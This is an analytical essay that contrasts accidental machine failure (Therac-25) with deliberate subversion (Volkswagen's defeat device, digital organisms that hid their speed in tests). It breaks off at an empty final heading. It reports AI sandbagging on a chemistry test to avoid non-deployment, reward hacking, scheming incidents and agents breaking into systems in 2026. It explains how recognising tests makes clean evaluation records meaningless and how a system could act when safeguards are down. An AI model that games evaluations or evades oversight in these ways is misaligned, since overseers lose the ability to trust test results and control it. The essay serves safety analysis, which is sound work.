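# Machine failure and deliberate subversion: whether the difference matters, morally and in practice

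## The question and the distinctions it needs

A machine can hurt people because a part broke or a program had a bug. It can also hurt them while working well, because its makers gave it the wrong target or its training left it with one that nobody chose. Researchers have also raised the possibility that an AI system that plans and acts over many steps might work against the people who oversee it and hide what it is doing. People disagree about whether such subversion differs in kind from failure. The disagreement is partly moral, about blame and betrayal, and partly practical, about which tests, safeguards and laws would prevent the harm.

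The same event can be both an "unintended consequence" and "deliberate subversion", though people often present the two as alternatives. "Unintended" describes the makers, who did not want the harm, and "deliberate" describes the machine, which selected the harmful action because it served some aim. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of research on AI risks, sorts scenarios in which humans lose control of AI by whether the system actively undermines control and whether anyone designed or instructed it to do so. Researchers have paid most attention to scenarios in which the system undermines control and nobody meant it to.

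*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents back to the people who run them, describes a company that tells an agent to reduce the number of customers who cancel. The agent discovers that aggressive, guilt-laden messages lower cancellations, and it escalates into harassment. The paper classes this as unintentional harm because it sorts cases by the operator's intent, which was benign. Yet the agent chose those messages for their effect. The company had asked for fewer cancellations when it wanted something more like contented customers. This mistake is a misspecification, which is a cause of unintended consequences rather than an alternative to them.

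None of this requires a conscious machine. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) sets aside consciousness and free will and uses the term "functionally intentional behaviour" for things like pursuing a specified objective or optimising for a reward. "Deliberate" and "aim" need only have that functional sense here.

### How a working system goes wrong

The simplest kind of harm is a reliability failure, in which the system does not do its job because of a bug, noise, missing information or lack of skill. Four other terms cover systems that competently do something other than what people wanted.

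*Misspecification* means that a system follows a stated objective, reward or instruction that differs from what the people who set it wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent raised that face by flipping the block over instead of lifting it. The flaw was in the reward, not the learning algorithm. A better reward would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily leave out one such condition. *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier, 2026) argues that human goals are always underspecified in this way. Someone sent out for coffee knows, without being told, not to buy a coffee plantation.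 A machine may lack that background knowledge, and greater skill does not supply it. Krakovna and colleagues note that a strong algorithm can find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification that a weaker one would have missed.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well by a route that the designers did not want. In another example that Krakovna and colleagues collected, people judged through a camera whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the agent learned to hover between the camera and the object so that the hand appeared to be grasping it. Misspecification is the fault in what the designers asked for, and reward hacking is the system exploiting that fault, so the flipped block is an instance of both. There is no sharp boundary between reward hacking and ordinary ingenuity. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on a spectrum with Move 37, the move by DeepMind's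 program AlphaGo that surprised expert Go players and proved pivotal in the game. They know of no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart; the difference depends on whether the people who set the task are pleased with the result.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, showed that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its objective is correct, if the wrong goal also fits its training. This is *misgeneralisation*. The standard example is an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. They rewarded it only for collecting the coin, which always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which in training had also got it the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system can have an imperfect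 objective and also learn it imperfectly.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines *scheming* as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what developers or deployers intend. A stricter definition also requires the hidden conduct to serve a longer plan. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives an example from research by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research. A model taking a chemistry test found a note warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well, and it reasoned that it should answer only some of the questions correctly. Deliberate subversion is a wider class. It covers any action against overseers, hidden or open, that a system selects because it serves an aim, foreseeing that the overseers would object.

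The chemistry test was a staged experiment, so it shows little about how often models behave like this outside experiments. Shaffer Shane and his co-authors searched more than 183,000 transcripts that users had posted on X and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. These include "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be misaligned without being hidden, or hidden without being misaligned, so the figure is not a count of models that schemed.

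### Four questions to ask of a case

The terms overlap, and people who investigate an incident rarely agree at once on which of them fits. It is more useful to ask:

- Did the makers want the harm?
- What was the system aiming at?
- Was anything concealed?
- Would the failure recur in the same direction?

If the makers wanted the harm, the case is one of misuse or fraud, however clever the machine. The machine's behaviour alone does not show whether they wanted it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that cheated on emissions tests, and Schneier argues that an AI system told to maximise performance and pass the tests might find the same cheat without anyone wanting it to. The makers did not want the harm in the cases of the block, the hand, the coin or the chemistry test, so calling them "unintended" does little to distinguish them.

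The system's aim has to be inferred from what its behaviour advanced or from reasoning it wrote down. Aim is distinct from concealment, which is any behaviour that keeps overseers from seeing what a system does, whether or not anyone intended it to. The hovering hand concealed its failure from the people watching, but the agent needed no notion of a watcher, because training reinforced the positions that won approval. The model in the chemistry test also hid something, and its written reasoning linked the hiding to what its overseers would do in response to its score.

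The question about recurrence separates noise from bias. An error that changes direction from run to run is a matter of skill or luck, while the coin agent would go to the wrong place every time. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the difference matters for repairs. Suppose a system plans by predicting the results of its actions and then scoring those results. If it fails because it predicts badly, the standard remedy of improving its predictions helps. If the scoring is skewed, the same remedy makes matters worse, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

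### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness, negligence

Criminal lawyers have long had to sort harms by state of mind, using a finer scale than "deliberate" against "accidental". The best-known American version is in the *Model Penal Code*. Open Casebook's *The Model Penal Code's Answer* explains that the Code is a model, not law itself, and that many legislatures have adopted it in whole or in part. Its drafters wanted to replace words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*. They settled on four grades, from most to least culpable.

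Suppose a driver backs a van out of a driveway and crushes a neighbour's bicycle. The damage is the same in each of the following cases, but his state of mind differs. He acts *purposely* if crushing the bicycle is his conscious object, perhaps because he dislikes the neighbour. He acts *knowingly* if he only wants to get to work, but sees the bicycle behind the wheel, is practically certain that he will crush it, and reverses anyway. He acts *recklessly* if he knows that the neighbour's children often leave the bicycle there, cannot see through his iced-up rear window, and takes the chance. The law requires him to have consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. He acts *negligently* if it never occurs to him that a bicycle might be there, although it should have, and his failure to notice the risk is a gross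 departure from reasonable care. If he checked properly and the bicycle then fell off a wall under his wheels, none of the four grades applies.

Two refinements matter for machines. First, a single act can carry different grades for different results. LawShelf, a provider of college-level law courses, gives the example of a woman who bombs an aeroplane to kill two passengers: she kills those two on purpose and the other ninety-eight knowingly. Second, under the Code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not exist. An AI agent that has been told its surroundings are simulated, but has growing evidence that they are real, is a borderline case under this rule.

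Scholars disagree about whether the grades can apply to a machine at all. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) finds it fairly simple to attribute a criminal act to an AI system and much harder to attribute a guilty mind. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) raises the prior question of what "intent" would mean for a model, and whose state of mind should count when a person hands a controversial decision to one. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) reviews a more hopeful argument by the legal scholars Lagioia and Sartor, that an agent with beliefs, desires and plans could meet the requirement of a guilty mind. But they had in mind an older, symbolic kind of AI, in which programmers write out the beliefs and goals explicitly, and a language model contains no such list.

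*Operational Agency* (2026) instead uses a machine's goals as evidence about people. It argues that the objective engineers gave a system encodes their own will, so a court could infer the developer's culpability from it. This works well enough for misspecification but badly for the coin agent, whose written objective was faultless. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, reject the idea of machine responsibility outright. They hold that language models extend a plot someone else began and cannot step back to question it, so they can never take responsibility for a plan as their own.

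Despite these objections, the scale has a more modest use. One can ask whether the harm was a system's goal, an expected side effect, a risk it registered and discounted, or something it never registered, without deciding whether anyone should blame the system.

### Three positions

Those who think that subversion differs in kind point to adaptation. A system that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over, whereas a cracked weld doesn't change when someone inspects it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) says that in misalignment "the AI is an adversary", while in mistakes there is no adversary and standard engineering practices such as testing can drastically reduce the risk. For misalignment, it would add defences from computer security that treat the AI system as an untrusted insider. Older engineering fields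 draw a similar line. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal about Chinese technical terms, describes safety engineering as concerned with hazards and failures rather than with an intentional, adaptive opponent. The distinction is also used in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). The safety case caps the probability of harm without human malice at 1 in 20,000, allots half of that to scheming and half to mistakes, and leaves the mistakes to a separate argument.

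The opposing view is that **harm is harm**, and that talk of motive distracts from causes and from the people responsible. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, complains that the word "rogue" lets companies avoid blame. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real systems during security tests in 2026, experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in test environments that humans had built. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that asking whether AI will hate people obscures how the harm could happen, because a system may seek resources or continued operation merely to finish a task. This is a good argument against talk of hatred but a weaker one against talk of aims, since its own explanation relies on them. Engineering provides a practical argument too. *Mission Aware Cyber-physical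 Security* (2017) builds on STAMP, a method that treats accidents as failures of control instead of broken parts, and on an extension that applies the same concepts to intentional disruption. However, the intentional party there is an attacker who exploits the system's vulnerabilities, and it is less clear that the method still applies when the opponent is the component under control.

Others see **a continuum**. CSIS puts ordinary errors, such as a chatbot's false statements, at one end and persistent malign objectives at the other. In the "gray zone" between them, a model exploits a loophole or conceals information to advance a goal it was given or has learned. The primer places the worst current cases there, and finds no demonstration that deployed models have lasting malign objectives. A continuum fits the examples above better than a clean division does, but it leaves open at what point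 ordinary testing stops being enough, which is the main practical disagreement. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) offer one answer for the break-ins of 2026 in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They argue that known precautions would have stopped the most prominent break-in, an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but will not contain more capable agents without further research on control.

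## Therac-25: a radiation machine that failed by accident

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of radiation. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, installed eleven of them, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three died from the overdose or its complications, and a fourth died of her cancer. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

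| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower | Survived with scarring and minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months |
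| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 when AECL reproduced the fault | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April |

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of the people who receive it.

### Two programming errors

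The machine had two modes. For shallow tumours it fired electrons at the patient, and magnets spread the beam over a safe area. For deeper tumours it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a target to produce X-rays, which a filter evened out and weakened. The equipment for both modes sat on a turntable. The basic hazard of such a machine is that the strong beam could come on while the turntable is in the wrong position.

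The operator at Tyler mostly gave X-ray treatments, and in March 1986 she typed "x" out of habit when she wanted "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return a few times to accept the other values and started the beam. Leveson and Turner trace what the program did in the meantime:

1. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, the program recorded that data entry was complete.
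2. One routine had already read "X-ray". It loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. This routine was supposed to watch for edits while it waited. But it set the magnets in several steps, and after the first step it cleared the flag that kept the watch going. It therefore missed any correction that the operator made and finished during the later steps.
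4. Another routine, running at the same time, did pick up the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. Nothing in the program compared the two results. The screen showed the corrected prescription and "beam ready", while the beam was still set for X-rays.

This is a race condition, an error in which the outcome depends on the timing of processes running at the same time. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had requested. The reading was far too low because the beam had overwhelmed the dose detectors. The operator was used to harmless pauses and pressed "P" to proceed, which fired the beam again. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken, so she did not know that the patient had felt a burn and was getting up to fetch help.

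The Yakima overdose of 1987 came from a different error. While the machine prepared for a treatment, the software ran a setup routine several hundred times. Another part of the program checked the turntable only when a variable in that routine was not zero. The programmer could have set the variable to a fixed nonzero number, but instead made the routine add one to it on every pass. The variable occupied a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator had turned the turntable to a position meant only for lining up the patient with a light. According to Leveson and Turner, he pressed "set" when the variable was at zero, and the beam came on at full energy with nothing in place to spread it.

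Nobody could establish which errors caused the other three overdoses, though an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought the Hamilton overdose probably had the same cause as this one.

### The missing interlocks

AECL's earlier machine, the Therac-20, had the same editing bug but injured nobody. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began to use it, then stopped for months. Beginners made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and Borger found that some of their editing sequences set off the bug that had killed the patients in Tyler. When this happened, independent protective circuits kept the Therac-20's beam from turning on, and the only damage was blown fuses.

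AECL had left much of this hardware out of the Therac-25, relying on software checks instead of mechanical and electrical interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from running in a dangerous state. Comparing the two machines is about as close to a controlled experiment as accident investigators get, though the machines differed in other respects. The circuits had protected for years against an error nobody knew about.

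AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 would not have revealed the gap. The company assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the calculation. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number. In *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, Leveson says the company confused reliability with safety. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL took this as proof that it was safe.

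This confidence shaped how the company answered the hospitals. After the Marietta overdose, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. After the Hamilton overdose, they suspected a faulty switch on the turntable but could not reproduce the fault. They modified the switch system and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times.

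When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the hospital's staff ruled out an overdose partly because of this figure. At one point they X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL wrote to them that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although it had known about the Hamilton case for months. After the first overdose at Tyler, AECL's engineers again said that the machine could not overdose a patient, and suggested an electrical fault. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service on April 7, 1986, and four days later a second patient there received a fatal dose.

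### Preventing a failure that has no aim

AECL's eventual repairs included a circuit that cut the beam after a single excessive pulse and a sensor that checked the turntable's position independently of the computer. Ed Miller of the FDA said he could not be certain that every dangerous software error was gone, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe if another appeared. An interlock can guard against unforeseen bugs because the engineer who fits it only has to know which state of the machine is dangerous, not how the machine might reach it.

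Testing helps less than one might expect. AECL's quality assurance manager claimed 2,700 hours of software testing, then clarified under questioning that he meant hours of use. Ordinary use would seldom have exposed either error, since both depended on what an operator did within a very short time. Realistic testing has to include practised operators who type fast, and beginners who do things no designer would think of, as the students in Chicago did. It also has to include operators bored by repeated malfunctions. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and people learned to ignore them. The FDA made AECL replace its numbered codes with meaningful messages and make the machine stop completely, rather than pause, after a dose malfunction.

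Incident reporting, the cheapest safeguard, was largely missing. US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries, so each hospital could assume that its own patient's burn was a freak event. Users eventually compared notes, and Leveson and Turner credit them with finding the problems and forcing AECL to respond. Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, worked with the operator until they could reproduce Malfunction 54. AECL could not reproduce it until he explained how fast the operator had to type.

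All of these methods depend on the fault staying the same while people look for it. Software that detects when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's did, would defeat the testing and might leave nothing unusual for anyone to report.

### Two safeguards, and when they amount to one

Engineers often add a second safeguard in case the first fails. Suppose that each of two safeguards fails once in 1,000 uses. The probability that both fail is

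P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

where the last term is the chance that B fails when A has already failed. If the failures are independent, A's failure makes no difference to B, so the last term is just 1/1,000 and the two fail together once in a million uses. A third independent safeguard would bring this down to once in a billion.

If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a single flaw that disables both, then when A fails, B fails slightly more than one time in ten. They fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times the rate given by simple multiplication, although each safeguard is as reliable as before. The Therac-25's dose display was worse still, because the strong beam that burned the patient also overwhelmed the detectors, so the monitor failed precisely when there was an overdose to report.

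Programs written by different people share flaws too. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-defence program without consulting each other, and ran every version on a million test cases. Twenty-three of the programs succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The students tended to make mistakes in the same parts of the geometry.

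Programs written by AI also tend to fail together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and found 429 joint failures against 115 expected. Many of the agents had drawn the wrong kind of circle around three points. Redundancy still helped, since grouping the programs in threes and letting the majority decide cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times. Voting removed errors unique to one program, but not errors that two of the three shared. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the gain in reliability that independence would have allowed,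 and less than 30% when the same model had written all three.

An interlock that is made of different parts and measures something different should share fewer flaws with the software than a second program would, but it is hard to know how many fewer. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems need.

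Even if two safeguards share no flaw, multiplying their failure rates gives only how often both are down, not the chance that a system looking for such moments will get through. Suppose both are down, by chance, at one moment in a million. A bug that strikes at random gets through once in a million strikes, but a system that can tell when both are down, and acts only then, gets through every time it acts. If the system can also disable the safeguards itself, the calculation is of no use.

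Hager's investigation shows how large the difference between an accidental and a deliberate malfunction can be, though he was trying to find the fault and have it repaired. His hospital had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first overdose. Once he knew the right keystrokes and had practised them, he could produce the malfunction at will.

### Who was to blame?

The Therac-25's makers did not intend any harm, and the machine had no goals of its own. Its display concealed the overdoses, in the sense that it showed a low dose, but nobody had designed it to do that. The errors were also systematic, because the same keystrokes at the same speed would produce the same result. A failure can therefore recur reliably in one direction without any goal behind it.

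An accident can still be someone's fault. Leveson and Turner object to the explanations "human error" and "software error" because investigators who settle for either one stop too early. Almost every cause of an accident can be traced back to human error, such as a designer's failure to provide a backup. If the cause is software error, the only remedies are to write perfect software or to use none. They accept the word "accident", which is in their title, and say that their goal is not to criticise the manufacturer, whose mistakes were common ones. They want investigators to go on to examine the decisions that let a single bug kill someone.

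One could object that this has no natural stopping point either, and that any decision looks reckless in hindsight. Leveson (2017) reports in *The Therac-25* that in every software accident she had studied over 30 years, someone had used a risk calculation to persuade decision makers that the accident could not happen. But someone who studies accidents won't see the calculations that proved right. A fairer test is whether anyone had pointed out the danger and a remedy before the harm occurred.

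Some of AECL's decisions fail this test and others are harder to judge. When it removed the interlocks, it had no injuries to learn from, partly because the old interlocks had hidden the bug. Its staff seem to have sincerely believed that an overdose was impossible. Under the Model Penal Code, that looks more like negligence than recklessness, which requires awareness of the risk. This excuse is weaker after Hamilton. AECL did not install an independent check on the turntable, although a consultant recommended one in September 1985, the Canadian regulator requested one that November, and the Hamilton clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986.

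That check would probably not have saved the two men in Tyler, because their turntable was in the right position for the corrected prescription and the beam settings were wrong. It could well have saved the patient at Yakima in 1987, whose turntable was in the wrong position. AECL's quality assurance manager told the FDA that changes planned after the Tyler overdoses would have prevented the Yakima overdose. AECL still had not installed them nine months after the second Tyler overdose, and the FDA had let hospitals keep using the machine.

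## Volkswagen's engine software and the digital organisms that played dead: passing the test without being safe

Unlike the Therac-25, which did not change when AECL's engineers looked for its faults, Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted less when someone tested them. Between 2009 and 2015 the company sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States that met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. In normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Nitrogen oxides help to form smog, which can worsen bronchitis and other lung diseases. A reported 11 million vehicles worldwide had the engine software, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act*.

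### How the software recognised a test

Regulators test a car's emissions on a dynamometer, which holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The car follows a published speed profile, or test cycle. The main American city cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11 miles. Because the cycle is public and always the same, anyone can repeat the test and compare the results, but a manufacturer also knows exactly what the test will involve.

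In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues used the engine computer's code and technical documents passed around by car-tuning enthusiasts to work out how the cheat operated. They found strong evidence that the supplier, Bosch, wrote the code and that Volkswagen enabled it by setting its parameters. The documents call the function an "acoustic condition".

When the engine started, the function treated the car as under test, provided that temperatures and air pressure were within a wide normal range. It then tracked the time and distance travelled. For each test profile it stored two curves giving the least and greatest distance that a car following that profile could have covered by any given moment. If the car strayed outside the two curves, the software ruled out that profile for the rest of the trip. Someone who joined a motorway and drove 17 kilometres in ten minutes would have left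 the city cycle's curves long before the ten minutes were up. Once the software had ruled out every profile, it switched the engine to road mode and weakened the emission controls.

Contag and his colleagues point out that such a detector can be crude as long as it errs toward assuming a test. The car then just runs clean for a while during ordinary driving, whereas failing to recognize a real test would get the manufacturer caught.

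Keeping emissions low had drawbacks, however. New York's attorney general alleged that the soot filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000. On larger engines, Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, used less of the urea solution that removes nitrogen oxides, because a bigger tank would have taken up space in the boot.

In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode. They changed the software so that it started in road mode and switched to test mode when it recognised a test. To make recognition more reliable, they added a check for whether the steering wheel had been turned, since nobody turns it during a dynamometer test. In the code that Contag and colleagues reconstructed, holding the wheel more than 20 degrees off centre for a second ruled out some of the test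 profiles. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

Volkswagen's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice leaves little doubt that people intended to cheat. In 2006 supervisors realised that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new American limit and attract enough buyers. An engineer warned colleagues that the function, which they had borrowed from Audi, was "pure" cycle-beating and could not be used in that form. Other engineers objected that autumn, and at a meeting in November a supervisor told them to carry on and, in substance, not to get caught. When engineers explained the software to two other supervisors in 2012, both told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it.

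On the Model Penal Code's scale, these people deceived the regulators purposely and polluted knowingly. They had no use for the extra nitrogen oxides, but they knew the cars would emit them.

### Road measurements and an admission

The evidence came from road tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the researchers fitted the cars with portable equipment and drove them over five routes in California, through cities, along highways and up and down hills.

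| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the legal limit | Laboratory city cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a storage catalyst | 15 to 35 times | Passed |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 5 to 20 times | Passed |
| Third car, with urea injection | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the hilly route | Not among the two cars tested |

The report called the cars A, B and C, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high emitters as Volkswagens. The researchers had checked all three cars for fault codes and found none.

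These measurements did not prove that anyone had cheated. Hills raise emissions, as the third car showed, and so does burning off the soot in a diesel car's filter. But the laboratory test starts with a cold engine, while the engines on the road were already warm and should have emitted less. The large gap between the road and laboratory results still needed an explanation.

Volkswagen spent more than a year offering false explanations, such as driving patterns and technical faults, and proposing repairs that would not remove the cause. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) asked increasingly specific questions. It also began running test cycles it had designed, and Volkswagen could not explain the results, according to CARB's *California to Receive $153M in Final Settlement with Volkswagen*. Regulators then threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 models.

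On August 18, 2015, supervisors approved a script that would have continued the concealment at a meeting with CARB the next day. An employee disobeyed the script and told the regulators that some cars treated their exhaust differently on a dynamometer. A supervisor formally admitted the cheat on September 3, while giving the false impression that he had only just learned of it. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

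According to CARB, its technicians' special tests forced Volkswagen's admission. The plea agreement adds the threat to sales and an employee who went against the company. Probably all three mattered. The tests made the official story hard to sustain, but regulators first learned the truth from the employee, and when a machine conceals something, there may be no insider to reveal it.

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* adds that earlier settlements over the cars came to $15.7 billion. Cars.com's *VW Diesel Crisis Timeline of Events* records that in December 2017 an American judge sentenced Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's environmental office near Detroit, to seven years in prison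 and a $400,000 fine.

German courts took longer. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel engine development, received four and a half years in prison, and Hanno Jelden, a senior engineer, received two years and seven months (Bloomberg Law, *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal*, 2025). The other two received suspended sentences of 15 and 10 months (Euronews, 2025). Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) covered a fifth criminal trial in November 2026, with six defendants.

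### Organisms that stopped copying themselves

A system can acquire the same trick when nobody wants it to. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve computer programs. One came from Charles Ofria, who worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional random errors, or mutations. An organism that performed certain tasks could run its code faster, which let it copy itself faster and take over the population.

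Ofria wanted to study a different trait, the ability to withstand harmful mutations. To isolate it, he had to stop the organisms from replicating faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system and measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment. If it was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

At first this worked, and replication rates stayed level. Then they began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved not to replicate when they received those inputs, but they replicated quickly in the main population. Lehman and his co-authors compare this to an animal playing dead in front of a predator.

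No organism needed to know it was in a test. A mutant that happened to stall on the test inputs would look slow, so the system would keep it. Its descendants could then become faster in ordinary conditions without risk of deletion. Ofria's rule also helped them by removing competitors that were fast in both settings.

Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution that the organisms encountered outside the test. This helped but did not solve the problem, because the organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of appearing slow during the test, and if it survived, it could still replicate quickly afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates down each family line and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

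This was a misspecification in the earlier sense. Ofria wanted to delete organisms that would be faster in the population, but his rule deleted organisms that were faster in the test. Lehman and colleagues list the case under misspecified fitness functions. A fitness function is the measure an experimenter uses to decide which programs survive. They also say that evolution has no foresight or intentions. Still, the organisms survived by concealing their speed, whereas the Therac-25's false dose reading did nothing to preserve the fault.

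### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that testers run *n* trials and see no failure. If the trials are independent and drawn from real use, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^n.

The testers want to know how large *p* could be without making their clean record implausible. The usual convention is to set the chance at 5%:

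(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the "rule of three", testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. More precisely, a system that failed more often than that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. AECL should have taken little comfort from its early record, because if each of Tyler's first 500 patients counts as one trial, their safe treatment ruled out only failure rates above about 0.6%.

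The derivation uses a single *p* for the trials and for real use. Write *p*(test) for the failure rate in trials and *p*(use) for the rate afterwards. The trials measure only *p*(test). If the system can tell the two situations apart and never fails in a trial, then *p*(test) is zero and the chance of a clean record is

(1 − 0)^n = 1,

whatever *p*(use) may be. A system that is always safe and one that fails every time outside the laboratory both produce a perfect record. The record therefore gives no reason to believe in one over the other, and three million trials would be no better than three thousand. A second test that the system also recognises adds nothing, just as two safeguards with the same flaw fail together.

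Test results can mislead even when a system recognises tests imperfectly. Suppose it recognises 99% of trials, behaves perfectly in those, and fails at its ordinary rate in the rest. Only 30 of the 3,000 trials then provide any information about real use. The bound on the failure rate rises from 3/3,000 to 3/30, so testers could rule out only failure rates above about 10%, while believing they had ruled out anything above 0.1%.

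None of these formulas contains a term for why the system behaves differently in trials, so the bound is the same whether an engineer programmed the behaviour, evolution produced it or the system planned it. The behaviour may even be innocent. A car that happens to pollute more on hills will pass a test on level ground as reliably as a car programmed to cheat.

Ofria's random inputs restored the link between behaviour in the test and behaviour outside it, because an organism could no longer recognise the test. Repeated trials would then have been some help in catching organisms that misbehaved only some of the time. An organism that ran fast half the time would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of looking slow in all of ten independent trials. But Ofria was testing a continual supply of mutants, so some could pass by luck. If 10,000 mutants each misbehaved 10% of the time and each had to pass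 30 trials, about 4% of them, or more than 400, would pass and go on to reproduce. The rule of three doesn't give the same assurance about these mutants as it does about a system chosen before the test, because they were chosen for having passed.

### What testers need to know, and what courts need to know

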